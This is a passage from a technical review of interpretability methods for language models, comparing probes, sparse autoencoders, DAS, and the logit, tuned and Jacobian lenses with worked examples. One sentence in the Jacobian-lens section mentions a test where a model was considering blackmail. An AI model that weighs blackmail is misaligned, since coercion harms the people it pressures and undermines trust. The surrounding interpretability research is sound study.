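where w is a direction and b is a single number. To train a probe for formality, a researcher collects states from texts that people have labelled formal or informal, and adjusts w and b until formal texts score above zero and informal ones below. There is one w for all inputs. Moving a state a given distance along w therefore always changes the score by the same amount, and moving it at right angles to w changes nothing. A probe doesn't require any view about how the model arranges its other features.

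A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the whole state:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The directions d₁ to dₙ, together called the dictionary, stay fixed after training. An encoder computes the strengths f from h, usually with a function that can't go below zero, and a decoder adds up the weighted directions. Training reduces the difference between h and this sum while keeping most of the strengths at zero. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) gives dictionary sizes of 16,000 to 65,000 directions for small models and up to 16 million for large ones, far more than the number of entries in h.

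So an SAE assumes that features have fixed directions, that their contributions add up, and that few are active at once. It needs this last assumption, sparsity, because a large dictionary can describe the same state in many ways. For example, if the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the state (3, 3) can be written as 3(1, 0) + 3(0, 1), as 3(1, 1), or as any of infinitely many mixtures of the two. Sparsity selects 3(1, 1) because that uses only one direction.

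### Reading a feature and storing it

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two meanings of "the feature is linear." A model stores features linearly if its state is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i. A feature is linearly readable if the dot product of h with some fixed vector rᵢ is always close to zᵢ.

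They illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy". As a numerical example, suppose the model stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 has the state 2(1, 0) + 3(1, 1) = (5, 3). The reading vector (1, −1) recovers the cat strength, 5 − 3 = 2, and (0, 1) recovers the happy strength, 3. Both readings are exact even though the stored vectors are not at right angles to each other, because each reading vector is at right angles to the other feature's stored vector.

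This matters for interventions, because even a perfect probe can supply a poor direction for steering or patching. Adding cat's stored vector to the state gives (6, 3), which raises cat to 3 and leaves happy at 3. Adding cat's reading vector instead gives (6, 2), which raises cat to 4 but lowers happy to 2.

Linear reading also needs more dimensions than non-linear reading. Suppose a layer must store m features, of which at most k are active on any input. A classical result shows that a non-linear procedure can recover the features' strengths from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). For linear recovery, Garg and colleagues prove that a number proportional to k² log m is enough and that the requirement can't be much lower. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the first figure and quadruples the second. Either way, a layer can hold far more features than it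 has dimensions. Adding a bias and a simple activation function to the reading step, as an SAE's encoder does, doesn't significantly change the capacity.

An SAE has separate weights for reading a feature (the encoder) and storing it (the decoder), and researchers have been unsure which set gives the feature's true direction. On this account a feature has two directions, one for reading and one for storing, and they can differ. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the two are almost at right angles, though they must nearly coincide if all the vectors have length close to 1.

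A probe needs only linear reading, which can work without linear storage. For example, a straight line can separate winter from summer even when the months are arranged in a ring. An SAE needs linear storage as well. There is some reason to expect linear reading in a trained model, because a layer typically begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. A single neuron can therefore pick up a linearly readable feature in one step, as Garg and colleagues note, quoting earlier work on toy models.

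### What the checks catch

The best argument for probes and SAEs is that they can visibly fail. If a probe does no better than chance on held-out texts, either the property isn't linearly readable at that layer or the training data was inadequate. With an SAE, the difference between h and its reconstruction is the part the dictionary doesn't explain. The logit lens, however, produces a ranking for any vector, including random noise, and the ranking doesn't show whether the assumption held.

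But passing these checks doesn't show that an SAE has found the features the model uses. In the (3, 3) example, the model might have written (1, 0) and (0, 1) as two separate features that happened to occur together. The SAE would represent them as one feature, (1, 1), with zero reconstruction error. A small error also doesn't mean that the missing part is unimportant, because the error measures only size, and a later layer may depend on something small.

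Bhalla and colleagues found similar problems in practice. All their probes reached 100% accuracy on both training and test texts, yet pushing states along the probes' weights was comparatively ineffective at making the model mention the topic. They attribute this to spurious correlations in the training data. Held-out texts from the same source don't expose such a correlation if they share it. The problem with the SAEs was their labels. A feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes also responded to beans, and reconstruction error doesn't measure whether labels are accurate.

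### The logit lens as 50,257 probes

The logit lens fits the probe formula almost exactly. Take the newer normalisation without mean subtraction, and let r(h) be the root-mean-square size by which it divides the state h. If we fold its learned weights into the unembedding, the lens's score for a token v is

score(v) = (wᵥ·h) / r(h)

where wᵥ is the token's column of W after folding. This is a linear probe with b = 0, apart from the division by r(h). Since r(h) is the same for every token, it can't affect their order, so the lens's ranking is the ranking of a set of linear probes. (GPT-2's LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which folds into wᵥ too, and it adds a constant for each token.) Applying the lens to the largest GPT-2 therefore means running 50,257 probes on a vector of 1,600 numbers.

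Because the logit lens uses fixed weights, it has no labelled examples to overfit, whereas a trained probe can succeed by picking up an incidental cue in its examples. But training also lets a probe adapt to the layer it reads, while the lens uses the last layer's directions at every layer. The lens therefore works only if properties are linearly readable, as a linear probe also requires, and if the layers share coordinates. It is also limited to properties that correspond to tokens.

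The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes linearity as probes do, and it allows less freedom to choose the direction. It's therefore misleading to contrast it with probes as if it were free of assumptions.

### Four methods in one framework

Bhalla and colleagues write the lenses, SAEs and probes in the same form. An encoder turns a state into feature strengths, z = σ(hD), where D is a matrix with one column per feature and σ is an activation function, often the identity. A decoder maps the strengths back to a state. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain D.

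| Method | Source of D | Features | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The model's unembedding | One per token | No training |
| Tuned lens | The unembedding after a learned map | One per token | Training on text |
| SAE | A learned dictionary | Thousands to millions | Training on text, then labelling the features |
| Linear probe | One learned direction | One | Labelled examples |

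SAEs already have a decoder, and Bhalla and colleagues built one for the two lenses from an approximate inverse of the matrix. This let them raise a token's score and convert the result back into a state. They edited states to get GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to mention one of ten topics, such as chess, yoga or San Francisco, in response to 210 open-ended prompts. An edit succeeded if the word appeared in the output.

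In this 2024 comparison, the lenses generally did best for an edit of a given size, except on Gemma 2, where a dictionary trained with labels was competitive. While the text stayed about as coherent as normal, the logit lens succeeded around 50% of the time and the tuned lens around 60%. SAEs and probes had a worse trade-off between success and coherence. Asking the model to discuss the topic worked better than every method.

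The test suited the lenses because each topic was a word or short phrase, and a lens edit raises a word's score. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to make the models write in French, they couldn't use the logit lens. The ranking might also differ for newer models and SAEs.

For the same topic, the SAE edits were nearly at right angles to the lens edits, even when both succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the lenses pick up what the model is about to output, while SAEs, probes and steering vectors tend to pick up the text it has already processed. If so, "the coffee direction" is ambiguous even when linearity holds, and stating the assumption openly doesn't show which direction a method has found.

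They acknowledge that an edited state may be off-distribution, but argue in defence that the residual stream is additive and that features are linear. Hewitt rejects this kind of appeal to architecture.

### Patching with a linear assumption

Distributed alignment search (DAS) makes the linear assumption explicit in patching. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it to test whether a network computes a particular intermediate variable. DAS is based on the theory of causal abstraction, in which a network counts as implementing an algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger (2025) uses that theory to describe activation patching, SAEs, DAS and steering in common terms.

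One of the first tests used a puzzle about two pairs of objects, in which the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The researcher guesses that the network first computes whether the left pair matches. For the input A A B B, the answer is "yes". In C D E E, the left pair doesn't match. If the guess is right, copying only the left-pair result from C D E E into the run on A A B B should change the answer to "no".

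To find where the network keeps that result, DAS learns a rotation Q and writes each state as z = Qh. It replaces the first few numbers of the target's z with the source's, rotates back and runs the remaining layers. Training adjusts Q to make the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions. The researcher then measures how often they match on held-out input pairs, a score called interchange intervention accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher chooses the algorithm first and then searches for it in the network.

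*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) also explicitly assumes that a rotated state consists of consecutive blocks of numbers, with variables in separate blocks. In the original method, the researcher has to pick the block size, though a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

DAS can fail on linear features because its rotation keeps the blocks at right angles, which linear storage does not require. In the earlier example, "cat" is stored at (1, 0) and "happy" at (1, 1), so the target (5, 3) has cat at 2 and happy at 3. Suppose the source has cat at 0 and happy at 1, which gives (1, 1). Copying only the cat strength should produce cat 0 and happy 3, or (3, 3). Swapping along cat's stored direction gives (1, 3) instead, which sets cat to −2. Swapping along its reading direction gives (4, 4), which has the right cat value but changes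 happy to 4. No other single direction works either. The swap succeeds if we first rewrite the state as a pair of readings, (x − y, y), which is a linear map but not a rotation.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers couldn't find the matching puzzle's variables in groups of individual neurons but found them after rotating the space. In a second task, about whether one word's meaning entails another's, DAS also found a representation that aligned perfectly with the proposed variable. But that representation could be split into representations of the individual words, so a perfect score doesn't show that the network represents the variable as a unit.

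DAS has an advantage over a probe because it measures what the network does with the information. But it too can succeed through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

### What happens without linearity

If rotations are too strict, one might allow any invertible map. That brings back the theorem by Sutter and colleagues, under which some such map will match a network to any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five conditions:

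- There are at most countably many inputs, which is true of text.
- Different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions explain why the result holds. If every input has its own state, a flexible enough map can identify the input and itself compute whatever intermediate value the algorithm would compute. After the swap, the inverse map need only produce a state from which the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer, and the third condition guarantees that such a state exists.

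The conditions are plausible for language models but not certain. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second condition almost always holds for transformers with random weights if rounding is ignored, and they acknowledge that the third can fail in theory.

Besides testing randomly initialised Pythia models, they repeated the matching puzzle. With linear maps, the alignment became much worse in the network's third layer, which looks like a finding about where the network keeps the variables, but the drop disappeared with non-linear maps. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on an untrained network. One proposed algorithm, which just copies the first object, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, though further tests suggested that the non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

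Training history gives the best evidence for keeping maps linear. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the name task at around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer non-linear map aligned almost perfectly at every stage, whereas the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned. Sutter and colleagues find this appealing as an argument for linearity but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

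They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is independent reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, one has to trade accuracy against the complexity of the map. Researchers had the same dispute about probes, since a complex enough probe can memorise the answers. Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 to control for how much a probe can memorise, but neither this nor any other proposal settled the dispute.

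One reply to the theorem is that whether a map works on new cases matters more than whether it exists. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this, because the non-linear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. Requiring a map to generalise to new names is sensible, and it makes the random-network results less alarming. But the maps did work on unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed the problem.

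*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* replies that claims about implementation were always relative to a class of permitted maps, and that the choice of class should depend on what we want the explanation to do. The paper also says that, as of 2025, no pretrained large language model was known to realise a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so and language models have linear features with several dimensions. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear encoding stronger. Some of the disagreement arises because finding a curved representation does not show that the model computes with it. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 conference presentation, accepts the problem and proposes using rules from linguistics to limit the maps.

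Keeping the maps linear isn't a complete defence. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia-1b for an invented rule of English in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation passed the test by linking a direction that separates the genders to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. Rotations alone were less successful, but the paper proves that they can do the same under stricter conditions.

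## Whether middle layers share the final layer's coordinates

Suppose a model has no final normalisation, its states have two numbers, and its vocabulary has two words. The direction for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the direction for "Rome" is (0, 1), so the first number is the score for "Paris" and the second is the score for "Rome". At some middle layer the state is (0, 2), and the remaining layers rotate any state (x, y) by a quarter turn to (y, −x).

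The logit lens multiplies (0, 2) by the unembedding and gets a score of 2 for "Rome" and 0 for "Paris", so it gives "Rome" a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. The model turns (0, 2) into (2, 0) before applying the unembedding, so it gives "Paris" about 88%. A lens that doesn't suit a layer can therefore produce a sensible word with a high probability instead of gibberish, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model's prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

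The later layers have to add (2, −2) to turn (0, 2) into (2, 0), and the lens gives the wrong result because it sets this update to zero. nostalgebraist expected training to keep such changes of coordinates small, but Hewitt objected that the architecture doesn't guarantee this. Their size in real models has to be measured.

### Rotation, offset and outliers

The lens can also fail when the coordinates match. Suppose the later layers only add (3, 0) to every state, without rotating it. The state (0, 2) becomes (3, 2), and the model gives "Paris" 73%. The lens still gives "Rome" 88%. The directions for "Paris" and "Rome" mean the same at both layers, and the lens is wrong only because it omits a constant. Belrose and colleagues describe this problem, in which the updates that the lens skips aren't zero on average.

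Normalisation causes a different problem. In many models, a few numbers in the state vary far more than the rest, and these outlier dimensions can be present at some layers and absent at others. In the example, the middle state could have a third number, making it (0, 2, 20), and the later layers could always reset that number to zero. The unembedding could then give "Paris" a weight of 0.2 on the third number without affecting the model's output, because the number is zero by the time the model applies the unembedding. With normalisation now included, which divides a state by its root-mean-square size, the final state (0, 2, 0) gives "Rome" 85%. The lens divides the middle state by 11.6 because of the outlier, which shrinks the score for "Rome" to 0.17. The outlier also gives "Paris" a score of 0.34, so the lens puts "Paris" ahead with 54%.

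Correcting a rotation requires a matrix that turns the state back, correcting an offset requires a constant, and correcting an outlier requires a map that removes the extra dimension. Researchers often call all three representational drift, meaning that a model represents the same feature differently at different layers. Strictly speaking, that definition fits the rotation but not the offset.

### Measurements on older models

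Much of the early evidence comes from Belrose and colleagues, who tested models now several years old. nostalgebraist had found readable predictions in GPT-2 but reported in 2021 that the lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, another open family of models. nostalgebraist then kept the model's last layer and skipped only the layers before it, but this helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues ran GPT-Neo-2.7B on the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

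The logit lens also worked poorly on the BLOOM and OPT families. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word was often the input token rather than a plausible next word. An input token is readable, so someone could mistake it for a prediction.

Belrose and colleagues also measured the logit lens's bias. They averaged the probability that the lens gives each vocabulary item over a large sample of text, then compared these averages with those of the model's real output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the difference was 4 to 5 bits, which means the lens's average probability for a typical token in the model's output was too low by a factor of 16 to 32. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, differed by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

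Because of this bias, one can't treat the lens's predictions at successive layers as beliefs updated rationally on new evidence. Rationally updated beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, but if the lens always gives some words too little probability in the middle layers, anyone who knows this can predict that their probability will rise in later layers.

Belrose and colleagues looked for drift directly by comparing covariance matrices across the layers of Pythia 12B. A covariance matrix records how much each number in the state varies and which numbers vary together. Two outlier dimensions appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. With these removed, the matrices became steadily less alike as the layers got further apart. Across models, the covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, the layer the unembedding fits.

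Comparing the covariance of states across layers can reveal drift in their coordinates but can't rule it out. If the states vary equally in every direction, a 90-degree rotation leaves their covariance unchanged, even if it moves "Paris" to where "Rome" was. A better test is whether a readout made for one layer works on another.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues could run that test because they had trained a readout for every layer. Their tuned lens changes the state before applying the usual final steps:

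TunedLens(h) = Norm( Ah + b ) W

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. In the rotation example, A would be a quarter turn and b would be zero. In the offset example, A would leave the state unchanged and b would be (3, 0).

Training starts with the identity for A, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training then adjusts A and b to minimise the difference between the lens's output distribution and the model's final output distribution on the same text, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because the target is the model's own prediction rather than the actual next word, training doesn't reward the lens for learning things about language that the model hasn't learned. The unembedding stays fixed, and training a new one for each layer took longer and often gave worse results.

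"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" found that the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in every model family it tested, and had much less bias. That is a weak test, because the lens is trained to do something very similar. The paper therefore also tested whether the lens relies on the same parts of the state as the model does. It identified the directions whose removal changes the lens's output most, then removed them from the model's own states. This tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too, which is evidence that the lens had found something the model uses and not just a statistical shortcut. It doesn't show that the model uses every word the lens displays.

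They then applied the maps trained for one layer of Pythia 12B to other layers and measured how much worse the predictions became. On nearby layers, the predictions usually became only slightly worse. They worsened more when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and worsening was −0.78). So neighbouring layers use nearly the same coordinates, and small differences accumulate over many layers. A map trained on a layer with the outlier dimensions also did worse on a layer without them than the other way round.

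Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked about as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as maps trained on Vicuna itself. At worst, the divergence from Vicuna's output rose by 0.3 bits per byte. In this case, fine-tuning seems to have left the model's coordinates mostly unchanged.

The tuned lens replaces the assumption of shared coordinates with the assumption that one affine map (a matrix and a constant) per layer is enough to translate between layers. It is also trained on the assumption that the final answer is the right thing to look for in a middle state, which matters more than the restriction to affine maps.

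### How far off the logit lens is in newer models

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison on eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained tuned lenses on 226 million tokens of text and counted how often each lens's top word matched the model's final top word. They divided the layers into three phases by how the trained maps change with depth.

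| Part of the model | Average share of layers | Logit lens matches the final word | Trained lens matches the final word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | about 1% | about 28–33% at layer 1 |
| Middle | 59% | about 3–10% | rises to about 56% |
| Late | 21% | about 30–50% | higher than the logit lens, though the gap narrows |

In roughly the first four-fifths of the layers, the logit lens's top word was the model's final word at most one time in ten. In many of the middle-layer cases, the trained lens could recover the final word from the same states with an affine map, so the mismatch there can't be explained by the model not having reached its answer yet. In the last phase, the layers make updates up to ten times larger, and the answer aligns with the unembedding.

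The late phase spanned roughly the same number of layers in deep and shallow models, while the middle phase grew with depth. If that pattern holds in other model families, the logit lens works in a smaller share of the layers as models get deeper.

The early-layer figures need more caution. At layer 1, a state contains little beyond the current token, and an affine map can learn which word usually follows it. For example, "States" is likely after "United" regardless of the rest of the sentence. Lombardo and colleagues take the trained lens's success as a sign that the model has already placed the final word among several candidates, but the map may supply some of that prediction itself. They didn't intervene on the states, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

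### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens uses the map that best predicts the model's answer from a middle state. The Jacobian lens instead bases its map on what the later layers do to that state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. To build one, nudge one number in the middle state by a tiny amount, run the later layers, record how much each number in the final state changes per unit of nudge, and repeat for every number in the middle state. (In practice an algorithm called backpropagation computes the table without actual nudges.) Because later tokens can attend to this one, the nudge also changes the final states at later positions. The method averages over all of these:

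J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here t is the position of the nudge and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average also runs over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, taken from text similar to a model's training data. The result is one square matrix per layer, and the lens is

JacobianLens(h) = Norm( Jh ) W

On a single prompt, a nudge might raise the score of "spider" for a reason specific to that sentence, so the method averages over many contexts to find what a direction tends to make the model say, now or later. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the default version measures the effect on the second-to-last layer's output because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

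Since J describes a first-order effect, it is exact only if the later layers are linear. The two-number layer that illustrated Hewitt's argument is not linear, because it adds ReLU(x − 2) to the second number. A nudge to x changes the second number by the same amount when x is above 2 and has no effect on it when x is below 2. If half the states fall on each side, the average rate is 0.5. J uses this average, so it is slightly wrong for both (5, 0) and (1, 0). It maps (5, 0) to (5, 2.5), while the layer gives (5, 3), and it maps (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), while the layer leaves the state unchanged.

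The Jacobian lens also has no constant term. If the later layers add (3, 0) to every state, a nudge to the state still passes through unchanged, so J is the identity and the lens gives the same output as the logit lens. The table shows the probability of "Paris" in the three examples, assuming the tuned lens has found the best map.

| | Rotation | Offset | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 88% | 73% | 15% |
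| Logit lens | 12% | 12% | 54% |
| Tuned lens | 88% | 73% | 15% |
| Jacobian lens | 88% | 12% | 15% |

The Jacobian lens loses no information about a particular state by omitting the offset, because a constant is the same for every input. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the layers, the matrix part of their tuned lens did almost nothing. When they removed the constant b, the lens's output became nearly identical to the logit lens's. They concluded that the tuned lens's advantage at these depths came from the constant alone and that the lens was ignoring the input.

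This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results on Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. A lens that ignored its input would give the same word everywhere, and no single word makes up close to 30% of ordinary text. The models differ, and the lens training may differ too. A tuned lens starts from the identity, so one trained too briefly could stay close to it. Nobody has tested both claims on the same model.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens's output in roughly the first third of the layers as noisy and largely uninterpretable, and there it looks much like the logit lens's output. So neither lens gives reliable access to the earliest layers.

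### Comparing the lenses on intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a known word that appears neither in the prompt nor as the predicted next word. The sets included questions that take two reasoning steps, arithmetic with several operations, and lines of verse that need a rhyme. They checked how high each lens ranked the hidden word at any layer.

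The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and word associations, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing in the rhyming and association prompts, where the next token was just a line break or a full stop.

On one two-step question, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars" and then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but it showed only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, on a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last. The tuned lens is trained to imitate the final answer and had learned to skip the steps that lead to it, so it showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" did appear in its list at some layers, but ranked below predictions of the output.

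Scoring the lenses by how well they predict the model's output reverses the ranking. The tuned lens is then the best at every layer, and the Jacobian lens is the worst through most of the network, below even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the Jacobian lens's low score is a strength, because a lens can predict the output well without showing how the model reaches it.

They also tested the lenses by intervening on the model. Each lens gives a direction for every word, and they could remove that direction from the state or swap it for another word's. On the two-step questions, removing the hidden word's Jacobian-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing its direction from either of the other lenses. Swaps along Jacobian-lens directions also produced the expected new answer substantially more often, in all three sizes of Claude model they tested.

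The inventors of the Jacobian lens ran these tests on their own company's models and chose the side-by-side examples to illustrate the other lenses' failures. But they also published their code, and others have since compared the lenses on open models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face model-sharing site, reports a single example from the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4b-pt, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens gave continuations such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers shown, "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens ranked "Spiders" first from layer 22 to layer 24, then gave "legs" and "claws".

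*MicroLens* provides stronger evidence from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. It asked the model for the capital of the state containing a given city, as in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's token, the Jacobian lens ranked the state among its top five words from a median of layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. A wrong state, taken from another question, never entered the top five of either lens.

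The Jacobian lens's lead shrank to one or two layers when *MicroLens* searched instead for the final answer to questions that the model went on to answer step by step. The Jacobian lens averages over effects on later tokens as well as the next one, so it can pick up "Texas" at "Dallas" even when the model is not about to write "Texas". Part of the 15-layer gap may therefore come from what the lenses measure rather than from a difference in coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues tried a version restricted to the present token and report that their qualitative results held, but nobody has separated the two explanations for the Gemma result.

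### Directions that survive but that the model doesn't use

*MicroLens* and Gurnee and colleagues also compared the directions that the logit and Jacobian lenses assign to the same word, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the average cosine was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so 0.06 is barely any agreement. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two sets of directions were also nearly at right angles in the first third of the layers, but their cosine reached about 0.7 by 58% of the way through, compared with 0.31 at a similar depth in Gemma. A layer range where the logit lens works in one model may therefore not work in another.

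These cosines suggest that middle layers don't share the final layer's coordinates, but an editing experiment in *MicroLens* seems to show that they do. *MicroLens* took the last token's state in prompts such as "Q: France / A:" and added the unembedding's direction for some other word, scaled to the state's length. From layers 6 to 8 onwards, that word became the model's top prediction in at least 90% of cases. The Jacobian lens's direction achieved this only from layers 22 to 30, and random directions almost never did. If Gemma's later layers rotated the stream as in the "Paris" and "Rome" example, the edit would have produced the wrong word.

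The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. The editing experiment shows that the later layers preserve whatever one writes along an output direction, as nostalgebraist expected of a network with residual connections. But the logit lens also requires the model's intermediate results to already lie along those directions, and the low cosines and late readings suggest that they mostly don't. The edit was also as large in norm as the state itself, so the experiment shows that a strong signal survives but is weaker evidence about a faint one.

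The same experiments found the reverse pattern for edits at an earlier token. Swapping "France" for "Japan" at the country's token should change the model's answer to "Tokyo". With Jacobian-lens directions, such swaps produced the new capital in 73% of cases at the best layer, compared with 2% for logit-lens directions at that layer. So in the middle layers, the direction that makes the model output a word differs from the one it uses to reason with that word.

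### Running the real layers instead

All three lenses replace the later layers with something simpler. The Geometric Lens, from *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026), keeps those layers but restricts every attention head to the current position, removing only the influence of other tokens. It needs no training or linear approximation, but it assumes that a state's meaning is what the model would compute from it without further context.

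They compared the Geometric Lens with the logit lens and with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into a separate prompt and has the model describe it. The test prompts told the model to imagine a world where two cities, such as Marseille and Lyon, had swapped names, and then asked about a landmark in a third city, such as the Louvre. Four open models nearly always gave one of the two irrelevant cities. At layer 20 of Microsoft's Phi-2, the Geometric Lens gave the correct city in 31% to 56% of cases, depending on the city, and the logit lens in 0% to 15%. The Geometric Lens matched or beat both alternatives in every comparison, though it scored only 6% on one set of prompts in Gemma-2-9B.

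Ma and Wolfinger chose layer 20 because their own lens had given factually correct words around that depth in earlier examples. This choice may have favoured their lens. They left out the tuned lens because it needs training. They also left out the Jacobian lens because, they said, it depends on a chosen sparsity level and has no unique result. That is true of a separate analysis in which Gurnee and colleagues break a state into a few Jacobian-lens directions, but the lens's ordinary ranked list of words doesn't require choosing a sparsity level.

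More generally, they dispute the assumption behind training a tuned lens, that a lens should decode each middle state to the final answer. They think middle states have their own meanings, which change across layers. For "The capital of France is", their lens's top token at around layers 20 to 25 of Phi-2 was "Paris" without a leading space. Only later was it the version with a space, which is the grammatically correct token here. They take this to mean that the model retrieves the fact before it determines the token's form.

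Which lens is most accurate depends on the target, because there is no independent record of what a middle state means. The tuned lens is the best choice for predicting the final output from an early layer. The Jacobian lens has the best evidence so far for finding intermediate words that the model doesn't output. The logit lens remains useful near the end of the network, where all three agree. Gurnee and colleagues also found it more useful than the tuned lens for studying internal computation.

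### What the Jacobian lens can't express

The Jacobian lens corrects for differences in coordinates between layers but keeps the logit lens's list of features, with one straight direction per token, so a concept that takes several tokens has no direction of its own. In a test where a model was considering blackmail, the lens showed only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues extended it with the template lens, which derives a direction for a longer word from the average state just before the model would write it. The template lens recovered "blackmail", but it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

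Averaging over contexts also hides some information that the state contains. *MicroLens* tried its swaps on antonyms and on translations into French, and they failed at least 93% of the time with either lens's directions. Copying the whole state from a prompt with the new word succeeded in 80% to 88% of cases, so the state did contain the information. The Jacobian lens had ranked these words only around 200th at their own token at layer 4, and words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. *MicroLens* suggests that the average preserves the effects a word has consistently. A country's name has much the same effect in every context, but the effect of "flat" varies across its 24 senses.

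To estimate how much of a state these directions cover, Gurnee and colleagues approximated each state as a sum of a few Jacobian-lens directions with positive weights, usually 25 at most. This adds the sparse, linear assumption of a sparse autoencoder to the averaging in J. The sum never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the states, but that small part had a large influence on what the model could report. They showed this by splitting the vector for a concept into the part that the lens could express and the remainder. Swaps along the first part brought the new word into the model's top five predictions 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swaps along the remainder. This test covered only naming, and a model also uses its states for many other things.

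### What a readable or unreadable output justifies

The lens can produce readable words even at a layer it doesn't suit, as in the rotation example and the repeated input tokens in BLOOM. A pattern of correct words, such as the right state for many different cities and never a plausible wrong one, is much better evidence that the lens can decode those words at those layers. This evidence doesn't extend to other words, layers or models, and the results still need to be compared with the lens's average output to rule out words that it scores highly on every input.

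In the capital-city questions, a word is also readable at a place where the model does not use it. Both lenses showed the state at the city's token and, in later layers, at the last token. Exchanging one state for another at the city's token gave the new state's capital in 92% of cases, but the same exchange at the last token succeeded in at most 8%. *MicroLens* could not tell the two places apart from the readings and had to change the state and run the rest of the model.

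An unreadable output supports much weaker conclusions. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, the logit lens missed the final word in most cases where a trained map could find it. A failure of the Jacobian lens is somewhat more informative because it rules out a simple change of coordinates as the cause, but the word may still have several tokens or senses. The model may also use a property without making it available as a word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in the past tense and asked for the next word. Claude chose one that fitted the tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens's output. It did appear when they asked about the time of the events in the same passage.

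The top words are also only a small part of what a lens computes. *What do your logits know?* asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions about images and recorded the tuned lens's scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer. Probes trained on those scores alone could recover much about the image that the question did not mention. So a lens's failure to display some information at a middle layer is not enough to show that the information is absent there.

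## How patching takes activations outside their normal distribution

The logit lens assumes that layers share coordinates, while activation patching assumes that later layers respond to the altered state much as they would to an ordinary one. How plausible the second assumption is depends on how much the experimenter replaces and with what.

The important question about a patched state is how far it lies from ordinary states, and in which respects. Asking whether some prompt would produce it exactly isn't useful. Vocabulary and prompt length are limited, so a model can produce only finitely many states, and almost any change to one of them gives a vector that no prompt produces.

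### From a whole layer to a single direction

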